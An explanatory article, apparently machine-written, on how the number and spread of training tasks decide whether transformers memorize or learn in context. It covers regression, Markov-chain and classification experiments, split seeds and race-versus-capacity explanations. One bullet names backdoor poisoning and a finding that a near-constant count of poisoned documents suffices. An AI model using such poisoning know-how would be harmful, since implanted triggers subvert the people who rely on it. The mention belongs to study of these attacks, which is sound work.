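# Sharp transitions in neural network learning as the training data vary

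## What is a sharp transition along a data axis?

When a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, trains on a few dozen regression problems, it learns to recall those problems and does badly on others. When it trains on tens of thousands, it can also solve regression problems that were not in its training data. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) showed this by varying the number of distinct problems while keeping the total amount of training fixed.

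A data axis is a property of the training data that an experiment varies, such as the number of problems. A sharp transition is a large change in what a network learns over a narrow range of one variable. Usually the change is a gradual crossover instead. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, a review of how performance depends on the number of training examples, Viering and Loog (2021) report that the error often follows a power law or an exponential. Under a power law, the error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−*b*), where *n* is the number of examples and *b* is a constant. If *b* is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the error, whether one starts from a thousand examples or a million, so no value of *n* stands out. Viering and Loog also warn that no single formula fits every case, and that more data sometimes makes performance worse. Sharp transitions are another departure from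 the smooth pattern.

### Training, testing and the prompt

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. The training program takes a batch of examples, computes the loss on them and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. Each update is a training step (or iteration), and one full pass through all the training examples, known as the training set, is an epoch. For example, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make an epoch of 20 steps (Google, *Machine Learning Glossary*).

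A low loss on the training set is weak evidence of understanding, because a network with enough weights can store the answers. Experimenters therefore keep a separate test set that they don't use for training. They say a network has generalized if it does well on both sets, and memorized if it does well only on the training set.

A transformer processes sequences of words, symbols, or pairs of images and labels. Its attention layers compare each element of the sequence with the others and retrieve relevant information, which further layers process. The input sequence is called the prompt. In-weights learning means answering from information stored in the weights during training, while in-context learning means solving a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning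 in Transformers*, separated the two with a pair of tests on handwritten characters. One test asked for the label of a familiar character when the prompt contained no example of it, so the answer had to come from the weights. The other showed two unfamiliar characters, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so the model could only answer by using the prompt.

The difference between memorizing and generalizing is more complicated when a model can use information from its prompt, because a test can present either a new example of a training task or a new task. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026), each task is a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for the next symbol given the current one. The transformer reads a sequence from one chain and predicts the next symbol. It can identify which training chain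 produced the sequence and apply the probabilities it has stored for that chain, which is memorizing even though the sequence is new. Or it can count which symbols have followed the current one so far in the prompt, which works for any chain.

Gibson and colleagues compared their networks with the best possible version of each strategy. The memorizing predictor is optimal if every task is one of the training tasks, and the generalizing predictor is optimal if tasks come from the whole distribution behind the training tasks. On the training tasks, the memorizing predictor does better because identifying a known chain takes a shorter prompt than estimating an unknown one. Training therefore rewards memorizing, so it is puzzling that a network with many but still finitely many training tasks would do anything else.

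### The data axes

Five kinds of property have served as data axes.

- The number of distinct examples. Studies of grokking, good test performance that arrives long after the network has fitted its training set, vary this number. One can also count distinct patterns and leave the size of the dataset alone. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements in every training set and changed only how many different grammatical structures the statements had.
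- The number of tasks, or task diversity. For a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error, the counterpart is the number of environments, such as mazes or game levels.
- Coverage, meaning the share, or the pattern, of possible concept combinations in the training data. A network might train on red circles, red squares and blue squares, and then face a blue circle.
- The frequency and clustering of items. Some words are common and most are rare, and a rare word that occurs once in a document tends to recur there. This tendency to bunch within one sequence and appear rarely elsewhere is burstiness.
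- The number of examples of one particular behavior. The usual case is a backdoor, an implanted behavior that appears only when a trigger is in the input. An experimenter can measure the dose as a count of documents or as a share of the corpus, and the choice matters: *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the count is what decides.

These properties are hard to vary independently. When Chan and colleagues raised the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600, each class necessarily became rarer. Likewise, if the number of training sequences is fixed, adding tasks leaves fewer sequences per task. Any statement about a data axis therefore needs to include what the experimenter held constant.

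### Every point is a different network

Such plots can also have the number of training steps (the time axis) or the size of the model (the scale axis) on the horizontal axis. The data axis is especially easy to confuse with the time axis, because "more training" can mean either more examples or more passes over the same ones.

Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, a survey, keep the two apart by definition. Their "observation" curve gives the performance of a learning method *a* as a function of the number *s* of training examples:

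*C*(*a*, *s*) = the average of *R*(*a*(*d*, *ω*)) over training sets *d* of size *s* and random seeds *ω*

Here *a*(*d*, *ω*) is the trained network and *R* is its expected error on data from the same source. The seed is a number that fixes the random elements of a training run, mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples. The "iteration" curve, *C*(*a*, *s*, *t*), holds *s* fixed and increases the training time *t*, so it shows how much the method can extract from repeated passes over the same *s* examples. The observation curve shows the effect of giving the method more information.

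So each point on a data axis is a separately trained network. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) maps the number of tasks against network size. Each cell is a separate training run, and a map of this sort took up to 1,000 runs. Researchers therefore don't observe a single network crossing a data threshold. A network that memorized 100 tasks stays as it is, and the network trained on 10,000 tasks is a different one that started from random weights. The scale axis also compares separate networks, and only the time axis follows one network as it changes.

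A comparison between separate networks also depends on when each run stops. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiments, the loss could plateau for about 35,000 steps before dropping, and the plateau lasted longer with more tasks. Some runs were still on the plateau when training ended at 50,000 steps. Those networks appear to have failed because there were too many tasks, but they may only have needed more training.

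### What "sharp" can mean

In the plainest sense, a transition is sharp if most of the rise in a score falls within a narrow range of the data axis. How narrow the range looks depends partly on the experimenter's choices. Experimenters often double the number of tasks from one point to the next, which locates a jump only to within a factor of two. Qin and colleagues found that networks trained on fewer than 5 distinct grammatical structures memorized, while those trained on at least 50 reliably learned a general rule. At 5 to 20 structures, accuracy on new kinds of sentence swung up and down during training. The full change, from 5 to 50 structures, looks abrupt on a plot that extends into the thousands but gradual on one that stops at 100.

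Strict grading can also make a gradual improvement look sharp. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts only if every digit is right, and errors in the digits are independent. A modest improvement in per-digit accuracy, from 90% to 99%, then raises the score from 35% to 90%.

"Sharp" can also describe a curve that steepens as another quantity grows, which is what Raventós and colleagues meant. With a fixed amount of training, their networks passed smoothly from the memorizing to the generalizing predictor as the number of tasks rose. When they gave every network more sequences per task, those trained on few tasks moved closer to the memorizing predictor, but those trained on more than a certain number of tasks moved closer to the generalizing one. This made the middle of the curve steeper. They inferred that the change would become abrupt with infinitely many sequences per task, which is an extrapolation,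 since no experiment reaches that limit. But they did measure the number of tasks at which the direction reverses, and this gives a threshold even when every curve looks smooth.

In the last meaning, runs that differ only in random seed split into two groups. Kirsch and colleagues trained 32 networks for each number of tasks, identical except for the seed. Almost all of them fell into one of two clusters, memorizing or generalizing. The first generalizing networks appeared at about 6,000 tasks, and with enough tasks every network generalized. Gibson and colleagues saw the same split with 64 seeds at 94 Markov chains. A network either learned the generalizing method early or still had not learned it after 50,000 steps.

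Split runs are easy to miss because researchers usually report an average. This table gives invented accuracies on new tasks, in percent, for networks trained with five seeds, A to E.

| Training tasks | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| 800 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
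| 1,600 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Every network in the table scores either 0 or 100. The mean rises by 20 points with every doubling of the number of tasks because the chance that a run succeeds grows, not because any network improves gradually. The median jumps from 0 to 100 between 400 and 800 tasks, but only one more seed succeeds there, as at every other step. An experimenter who ran only seed C would put the threshold at 200 tasks, and one who ran only seed B would put it at 3,200. Gibson and colleagues found that thresholds in real networks also differed from seed to seed, so they shifted each seed's curve horizontally to align the thresholds before overlaying the curves. Doing the same with the five columns above would produce a single step.

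The mean of 40% at 400 tasks could also come from five networks that each score 40%. The difference matters a lot to anyone about to train one network, but the average doesn't show it. The standard learning curve loses this information because *C*(*a*, *s*), as defined above, already averages over seeds.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give an example with a real language model in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, reset its last layers to random values under 80 different seeds, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to 0% because they did not produce a valid answer choice. At 10%, the runs split into a group near 0% and a group at or above 25%, the score for random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs reached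 about the guessing level or better. The runs that improved mostly learned the answer format, along with some knowledge. The two groups at 10% remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so grading does not explain the split.

A sharp rise in average accuracy can hide a split between training runs that learn a rule and runs that don't. Zhao and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder one based on word order. They varied the share of other sentences in the data that favor the correct rule. At a share of 10%, mean accuracy on sentences that tell the two rules apart jumped from near 0% to 80%, but each run scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Some runs still followed the crude rule when the share was 100%.

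Runs do not always form two clear groups either. On the same grammar task, Qin and colleagues found runs whose accuracy kept oscillating until the end of training, and the two clusters were clear only after they excluded those runs. Detecting a split also takes more runs than most experiments include. If half of all runs succeed, the probability that every run has the same outcome by chance is 1 in 4 with three runs and 1 in 512 with ten.

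## How many training tasks does a transformer need before it can learn new ones from its prompt?

In the experiment that most later work builds on, Raventós and colleagues found that a transformer needed between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks before it could learn new ones from its prompt. That range is for one kind of regression problem and one size of network, and a smaller network needed only about an eighth as many. The number therefore doesn't carry over to other settings, but in those settings too, a network that trains on a fixed list of tasks stops specializing in them once the list is long enough.

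### Two ways to solve a regression problem

Each task in the experiment is a vector *w* of eight numbers. An example of the task is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a vector of eight random inputs and

*y* = *w*·*x* + noise

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and the noise has variance *σ*² = 0.25. The transformer reads a sequence of 16 pairs that share the same *w*, and predicts each *y* from its *x* and the pairs before it. The prompt doesn't state *w*, so the network must infer it from the examples.

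Before training, Raventós and colleagues drew *M* task vectors from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve for each of the eight entries) and kept them fixed. Every training sequence used one of these *M* tasks with fresh inputs and fresh noise, so the network never saw the same sequence twice and could memorize only the tasks. The main network had 8 layers and saw 128 million sequences, whatever the value of *M*. Each task therefore came up in about two million sequences when there were 64 tasks, and in about 3,900 when there were 32,768.

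Regression is a convenient choice because the memorizing and generalizing predictors both have exact formulas. Each one estimates *w* from the examples so far and applies the estimate to the next input. The memorizing predictor, which Raventós and colleagues call the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, takes a weighted average of the training tasks:

*ŵ* = *p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂ + … + *p*<sub>M</sub>*w*<sub>M</sub>, with *p*ᵢ proportional to exp(−*E*ᵢ / 2*σ*²)

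*E*ᵢ is the sum of task *i*'s squared errors on the examples so far, and the weights *p*ᵢ add up to 1. A task that fits the examples badly quickly loses influence.

The generalizing predictor is ridge regression:

*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

The rows of *X* are the inputs so far, *y* lists the matching outputs, and *I* is the identity matrix. Without the term *σ*²*I*, this would be ordinary least squares, which finds the *w* that fits the examples best. The extra term pulls the estimate toward zero, which helps avoid fitting noise when there are few examples. The training tasks do not appear in the formula.

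A one-dimensional example shows how the two differ. A task is then a single slope, and the ridge formula reduces to the sum of *xy* divided by (the sum of *x*² plus *σ*²). Suppose the two training tasks have slopes +1 and −1, and the prompt comes from a new task with slope 0.5. The first example in the prompt is *x* = 1, *y* = 0.5.

- Slope +1 predicts 1 and misses by 0.5, so its weight is proportional to exp(−0.25/0.5) = 0.607.
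- Slope −1 predicts −1 and misses by 1.5, so its weight is proportional to exp(−2.25/0.5) = 0.011.
- The memorizing estimate is (0.607 − 0.011) / (0.607 + 0.011) = 0.96.
- The ridge estimate is 0.5 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4.

With ten such examples in the prompt, the ridge estimate becomes 5 / 10.25 = 0.49, close to the true slope. The memorizing estimate moves further from the true slope, to 1.00, because the examples now rule out −1 almost completely, leaving +1 as the only candidate.

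The ranking flips if the prompt comes from a training task. The lower half of this table uses the slope +1, with examples *x* = 1, *y* = 1.

| True slope | Examples | Memorizing estimate | Ridge estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (new task) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (new task) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 1 (training task) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 (training task) | 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The memorizing predictor would predict reasonably well for the slope 0.5 if the training slopes included one close to it. In one dimension, a few dozen slopes leave no large gaps. In eight dimensions, the gaps shrink very slowly as training tasks are added, and even with tens of thousands of them, the memorizing predictor is still clearly worse than ridge regression on new tasks.

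### The drift and the threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer performed like the memorizing predictor, doing as well as possible on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it gradually became more like ridge regression. It began to do better than the memorizing predictor on new tasks but worse on the training tasks, which means it no longer fully minimized its training loss. This change took about eight doublings of *M*.

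The threshold appears only when the amount of training varies along with the number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the batch size, which increased the number of sequences per task by the same factor. For networks trained on 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ tasks (1,024 to 16,384), the extra sequences moved predictions away from ridge regression. The effect reversed somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, above which the extra sequences moved predictions toward ridge regression. The reversal happened at the same point when they doubled the number of training steps instead of the batch size.

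The reversal is surprising because training rewards memorizing no matter how many tasks there are. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) reproduced both outcomes with a 2-layer transformer and half the noise variance. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and later moved to the memorizing predictor. Proposed causes of the threshold include a race between the two solutions and a limit on what the network can store.

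Raventós and colleagues also tested tasks on a path between two training tasks, where the midpoint is far from anything in the training data. With 32 training tasks, the transformer's error matched that of the memorizing predictor all along the path. With 1,024, it beat the memorizing predictor at the midpoint but did not match ridge regression. With 32,768, it did as well as ridge regression even at the midpoint.

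### Why they call it non-Bayesian

Both predictors are Bayesian, meaning that each starts from a prior, a set of weights on the possible tasks, and updates those weights as examples come in. The memorizing predictor's prior puts equal weight on the *M* training tasks and none on any others. Ridge regression's prior is the Gaussian distribution from which the experimenters drew the training tasks.

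Xie and others had proposed that in-context learning is Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the prior. Below the threshold, the regression results fit that theory well. Above it, the network's predictions match those from the Gaussian prior, even though the network trained on only *M* samples from that distribution and the mismatch raises its training loss. The network is therefore "non-Bayesian" in the fairly narrow sense that it departs from the prior defined by its training data.

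As the number of training tasks *M* goes to infinity, the two priors become practically the same, and the memorizing predictor turns into ridge regression. But this doesn't explain the transformer's behavior, because the transformer matched ridge regression at a much smaller *M* than the memorizing predictor did.

The second is that the network memorizes the tasks imprecisely, and that this imprecision helps with new tasks. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each training task in the memorizing predictor's prior with a small Gaussian cloud, choosing the width that gave the best results on new tasks. With 2¹³ or more training tasks, the transformer still beat this smoothed predictor. The test rules out only imprecision that is equal in every direction and for every task, but the smoothed predictor had the advantage of being tuned on the same distribution used to evaluate it.

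They also averaged the weights of a small transformer trained on *M* tasks with those of one that got a new task in every sequence. When *M* was about 2¹³ or more, the averaged network had nearly as low a training loss as the two originals. With fewer tasks, it did much worse. This suggests that the networks trained on many tasks had found much the same solution as the one trained on unlimited tasks.

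*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes training itself as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors, with a prior that favors the simpler one. The memorizing predictor gets more complex with every added task, so it takes more training data to outweigh the prior's preference for the simpler predictor. On this account, the training process can be roughly Bayesian even when the network's predictions depart from the training prior.

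### What moves the threshold

Raventós and colleagues repeated the experiment in 16 and 32 dimensions, using a larger network, lengthening the prompts in proportion to the dimension and keeping the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The threshold was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, so it doubled each time the dimension doubled. The number of tasks needed to fill the space evenly grows much faster, rising exponentially with the dimension. With about a million training tasks, the memorizing predictor moved further from ridge regression as the dimension rose, while the transformer stayed about equally close to it. These results are weak evidence for a linear law, because there are only three thresholds and each is known only to within a factor of two.

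Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, lowered the threshold. But above the threshold, networks with more weight decay ended up further from ridge regression.

A bigger network may need more training tasks before it generalizes, at least up to a point. A small transformer with 4 layers and half the width had its threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, even when it trained on eight times as much data. Making this network wider or deeper raised the threshold, but making the main network wider had no visible effect. Although the small network had a lower threshold than the main one, it was less accurate once past it.

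The distribution of *w* mattered less. When its entries came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the threshold again fell between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ training tasks. Ridge regression is not the best predictor here, so Raventós and colleagues compared their models with a transformer trained on unlimited tasks.

### Classification and Markov chains

Kirsch and colleagues had already found a similar transition in classification. They started from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and made each task by applying one random linear transformation to the pixels of every image and randomly permuting the ten labels. The transformer saw up to 100 images from one task, with the correct labels of the earlier ones, and had to label the next.

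The transformer's behavior went through three phases as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, it labeled even the first image of a training task correctly and did not improve with more examples. With more tasks, it needed some examples to identify which training task it had been given, and those examples improved its accuracy only on training tasks. With at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks, it also improved on new tasks. What it learned also worked to some extent on other kinds of image. After training only on scrambled digits, it labeled the 100th item correctly 62% of the time on pictures of clothing, but only 19% on small color photographs, where guessing gives 10%.

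The last transition was quick for digits and much smoother when Kirsch and colleagues built the training tasks from the clothing pictures. It also required a large enough network, which seems to conflict with the finding that extra size raises the threshold in regression. Both can be true if a network needs a certain size to carry out a general learning method, and extra size beyond that mainly makes it easier to store tasks. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly.

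The table sets the thresholds for regression and classification side by side.

| Training tasks | Number at the transition | What marks the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Regression in 8 dimensions, main network (Raventós and colleagues) | 16,384 to 32,768 | Extra sequences per task start to favor ridge regression |
| The same, small network | 2,048 to 4,096 | The same |
| Scrambled digits (Kirsch and colleagues) | About 6,000 to 8,000 | Networks start to improve on new tasks within a sequence |

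The networks, the prompts and the criteria differ between the two experiments, so the figures can't rank the tasks by difficulty.

Gibson and colleagues also found a threshold in the number of training tasks when they trained transformers on Markov chains. Below it, the transformers learned to identify the training chains and failed on new ones. Above it, they first predicted the next symbol from how often each symbol occurred, then abruptly switched to counting which symbols follow which. The switch came after the same number of training steps regardless of the number of chains.

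### Tasks from only part of the space

In all these experiments, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the training tasks leave out a whole region. They used regression in 10 dimensions with every *w* of length 1, so the possible tasks form the surface of a sphere. Training tasks came from a cap around one pole. The cap's size is the angle from the pole to its edge, so a 90° cap covers half the sphere and a 180° cap covers all of it. The network got a new task from the cap in every sequence, so the number of tasks was not a constraint.

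They trained twelve networks, with caps from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. With caps below about 120°, the networks did well inside their cap and worse outside it. With caps of about 120° or more, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noise in the data, the transition moved to about 135°, only one step higher. It was also at about 135° for a yes-or-no version of the task, and at 60° or 135° for a nonlinear version, depending on how the experimenters drew the parameters.

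These networks also departed from the ideal Bayesian predictor for their training data. That predictor gives no weight to tasks outside the cap, so for a task near the opposite pole, the best it can do is choose the nearest task at the cap's edge. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more were already more accurate than that predictor there. Specializing does have an advantage when the prompt contains only a few examples. In that case, the networks trained on small caps were more accurate inside their cap than ordinary least squares.

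A 120° cap covers 75% of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, because most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. Yet Goddard and colleagues found the transition near 120° in both cases, and with 2, 3 or 10 layers. The angle therefore predicts the transition better than the share of the task space does. Unlike this angle, the threshold number of tasks rises with the dimension.

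To see how the two kinds of diversity interact, they trained 480 networks with different cap sizes and with 4 to 2,048 distinct tasks. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the cap. Those trained on more tasks from a small cap generalized only inside it, while those trained on many tasks from a wide cap generalized to the whole sphere. Here 2,048 tasks could be enough, far fewer than the 16,384 or more in the earlier regression experiment. But the prompts were longer, and success meant an error below a fixed cutoff, an easier test than the reversal Raventós and colleagues looked for.

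### Counting directions instead of tasks

A large set of training tasks can still lack variety. For example, ten thousand regression tasks that differ only in the first entry of *w* contain no information about the other entries. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, make this precise with subspaces, which generalize lines and planes through the origin to higher dimensions. Suppose some training tasks have the form (*a*, 0, 0) and the rest have the form (0, *b*, 0). The task (1, 1, 0) never occurs in training, but it is a linear combination of directions that do. The set of all such combinations is called the span of the training tasks, and it does not include (0, 0, 1).

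For linear attention, a simplified transformer layer that is easier to analyze, Kwon and colleagues prove that the best-trained model handles every task in the span. As the prompts grow longer, its error falls to the noise variance *σ*², which no predictor can avoid. If the test tasks come from a subspace tilted at an angle *θ* away from the span, the error instead approaches

*q* sin²(*θ*) + *σ*²

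where *q* is the number of dimensions in the span. With *q* = 10, a tilt of 30° adds 2.5 to the error. At 90° it adds 10, which is as bad as always predicting zero. The error grows smoothly with the angle, with no threshold. A full transformer of the GPT-2 type, trained on tasks from two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space, behaved as the formulas predict.

By this measure, some of what looks like generalization to new tasks is recombination of directions seen in training. This cannot fully explain the spherical cap results, though. Even a 15° cap contains ten independent directions and so spans the entire space, yet networks trained on small caps did badly outside them. The span limits what a network can learn from its tasks, but whether a full transformer reaches that limit also depends on how the tasks are spread within the span.

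Diversity can also mean mixing different kinds of task. This can shorten the plateau, whereas adding more tasks of the same kind lengthened it in Kirsch and colleagues' experiments. In *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024), a transformer had to infer from examples which of four words to select, and its loss stayed on the plateau for over 180,000 steps. When the training data also included the two-word version of the task, the plateau lasted 3,200 steps.

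Kwon and colleagues attribute such speedups to structure the tasks share. Directions that two kinds of task have in common get a stronger training signal, so the network learns them first and then quickly learns the rest. In their model, however, this shortens the slowest stage of training by at most about 17%, far less than in the word task, where the plateau became more than fifty times shorter.

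## Is the task threshold set by a race between two solutions or by limited memory?

There are two main explanations of why a network stops specializing in its training tasks once there are enough of them. One is a capacity limit, the most a network of a given size can store however long it trains. If memorizing all the tasks would exceed that limit, a general method is the best the network can do. The other is kinetic competition, a race in which the solution that forms first removes the training signal for the other. More tasks take longer to memorize, so beyond some number the general method forms first.

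Experiments on small transformers support both explanations, but at different numbers of tasks. The race between the two solutions determines whether the model learns the general method. Whether the model then keeps that method probably depends on its limited capacity.

Changing the size of the network can't distinguish between the two explanations. When Kirsch and colleagues trained a plain classifier that saw one image at a time, the number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, as if each weight held a fixed amount of information. Extra width or depth also raised the regression threshold of the small transformer that Raventós and colleagues trained. A capacity limit predicts this, but so does a race, if larger networks memorize faster. A better test changes how fast a solution forms without changing how much the network can store.

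### Remembering a label or looking it up

*Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) uses a problem in which both solutions are simple. Before training, Nguyen and Reddy drew *K* items, each a random vector of 63 numbers, and gave each a permanent random label, +1 or −1. Each training sequence shows *N* = 100 of these items with their labels, then repeats one without its label, which the network must predict. The network can remember the label from earlier sequences (in-weights learning) or find the item's earlier appearance in the current sequence and copy its label (in-context learning). Only in-context learning works for new items. *K* stands in for task diversity here, although it counts items rather than tasks.

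Their transformer had one attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of ordinary layers that processes each position separately. It memorized the labels and failed on new items when *K* was far below about 10,000, but looked labels up instead of memorizing them when *K* was far above that.

To explain the switch, Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model with two separate parts. The MLP sees only the final item, so all it can do is memorize. The attention part sees the prompt and has just two adjustable numbers: *β* sets how strongly it favors items that match the final one, and *w* sets how much its answer counts. The share of attention that goes to the matching copy is

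*e*^*β* / (*e*^*β* + *N* − 1)

With *N* = 100, the share is 1% at *β* = 0, 60% at *β* = 5 and 99.6% at *β* = 10.

The model adds the scores from the two parts and turns the sum into a probability. Early in training, when *β* and *w* are close to zero, the loss is approximately

loss ≈ (loss of the MLP alone) − (*c*₁/*N*)(*e*^*β* *w* − *c*₂*w*²/2)

The important quantity is *c*₁, the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts at ½, which is guessing, and falls toward 0 as the MLP memorizes. (*c*₂ also depends on the MLP and stays between 0 and 1.) Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the two numbers at the rates

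d*w*/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*)(*e*^*β* − *c*₂*w*)

d*β*/d*t* = (*c*₁/*N*) *w* *e*^*β*

Both rates are small because they are divided by *N*, so the network sits on a plateau at first. As *w* increases, it makes *β* grow faster, and *β* then speeds up its own growth through *e*^*β*, so the ability to look up labels appears suddenly.

Both rates also contain *c*₁, which makes the two parts compete. Once the MLP gets the labels right, looking them up no longer lowers the loss, and the attention part stops learning. Before it forms, the attention part contributes so little to the loss that the MLP memorizes as if the attention part were absent.

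### The condition for in-context learning

If the MLP learned nothing, *c*₁ would stay at ½ and the attention part would form after a time

*t*<sub>ICL</sub> ≈ *N*√(2π) *e*^(−*β*₀)

where *β*₀ is the starting value of *β* and time is proportional to the number of training steps. When the MLP does learn, the attention part progresses more slowly. Nguyen and Reddy track its progress with a kind of clock:

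*I*<sub>K</sub>(*t*) = 2 × the integral of *c*₁ from time 0 to *t*

The clock runs at normal speed while the MLP is guessing and slows down as *c*₁ shrinks. In-context learning appears if the clock gets to *t*<sub>ICL</sub> at all, which means

*t*<sub>ICL</sub> < *I*<sub>K</sub>(∞)

Both explanations of the threshold are cases of this condition. In the capacity-limit case, the MLP can't store all *K* labels, so *c*₁ never reaches zero, the clock runs forever and in-context learning always appears eventually. Data in which most items are very rare can have the same effect. In the kinetic-competition case, the MLP can store the labels, so the clock's total is finite, and the threshold is the *K* at which this total equals *t*<sub>ICL</sub>.

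Nguyen and Reddy trained the MLP by itself on between 500 and 50,000 items to find out which case applied. The total, which amounts to the time needed for memorizing, was finite throughout, so capacity did not set the threshold near 10,000. The total grew roughly as *K*^0.7.

This predicts that the threshold should grow with prompt length *N* as *N*^1.43. For example, doubling *N* from 100 to 200 doubles *t*<sub>ICL</sub>. For memorizing to take twice as long as well, *K* has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, which moves the threshold from 10,000 items to about 27,000. In the full transformer, Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41.

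This is good evidence that a race sets the threshold, because the predicted exponent came from a separate experiment on the MLP alone. A capacity limit gives no reason to expect that exponent, since a longer prompt doesn't change how many labels the MLP can store.

The effect of a small change to the data supports the same conclusion. Normally the labels in a prompt are not exactly balanced, and the more common one is slightly more likely to be correct. This weak hint pushes *w* in the direction that leads to looking labels up. Nguyen and Reddy removed the hint by putting exactly 50 of each label in every prompt, which did not change the amount to memorize. The threshold rose a lot, and many runs never learned to use the prompt.

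### Why runs near the threshold split

*t*<sub>ICL</sub> depends exponentially on the starting value *β*₀, which differs from seed to seed. Lowering *β*₀ by 0.2 makes *t*<sub>ICL</sub> 22% longer and raises the threshold by about a third. Over a range of *K*, whether the in-context solution wins the race therefore depends on the seed.

This explains why both outcomes occur. Few runs succeed late because the clock slows down just when a close race needs more time. As a simplified example, suppose that *c*₁ decays exponentially, so that the clock approaches a final value *T*, and that the attention part needs 100 units on the clock.

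| Final value *T* of the clock | Time at which in-context learning appears |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 105 |
| 200 | 139 |
| 150 | 165 |
| 110 | 264 |
| 101 | 466 |
| 99 | Never |

A run takes longer than 264 only if *T* falls between 100 and 110. Most runs therefore succeed fairly early or not at all. Nguyen and Reddy saw this split when they trained about 250 networks near the threshold, on 9,666 items for up to about 450,000 steps.

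### Solutions that share parts

The calculation assumes that the two solutions use separate parts of the network, which isn't always true. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs to label handwritten characters. The competing solution to in-context learning was a hybrid in which the network stored which label belonged to a character, but could produce that label only if it was somewhere in the prompt. Both solutions used nearly the same second layer and differed in what the first layer did.

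The hybrid even made the competing solution, in-context learning, faster to learn. When Singh and colleagues reassigned the labels at random in every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, the network got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid solution.

But the order in which the solutions formed still mattered. After the hybrid had fully formed, more training on data that allowed both solutions did not produce in-context learning. So a solution that forms first can block another even when they share parts, though Nguyen and Reddy's formulas may give the wrong threshold in that case.

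### Four solutions for Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues looked for both kinds of limit in one network. Their tasks were Markov chains over ten symbols, and their transformer had two attention layers, each followed by an MLP. They found four solutions, which differ in what they take from the prompt and in whether they rely on stored chains.

| Solution | What it takes from the prompt | How it predicts the next symbol |
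|---|---|---|
| Single-symbol generalizing | How often each symbol occurs | Uses these frequencies, ignoring the current symbol |
| Pair generalizing | Which symbols have followed the current one | Uses these frequencies |
| Single-symbol memorizing | How often each symbol occurs | Identifies the training chain and retrieves its stored probabilities |
| Pair memorizing | Which pairs of neighbors occur | Identifies the training chain and retrieves its stored probabilities |

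To find the circuit, or set of connections, that carries out each solution, they replaced the signal on one connection at a time with an average signal and measured how much the predictions changed.

The pair-generalizing circuit is an induction head, a mechanism that researchers had already found in large language models. Given the sequence A C B A C D A D B A, the first attention layer attaches to each symbol a copy of the one before it. The second layer takes the current symbol, A, and attends to the positions with an attached A. Those positions hold C, C and D, so the network predicts C with a probability of about two thirds and D with about one third. The procedure needs no stored information about the chain.

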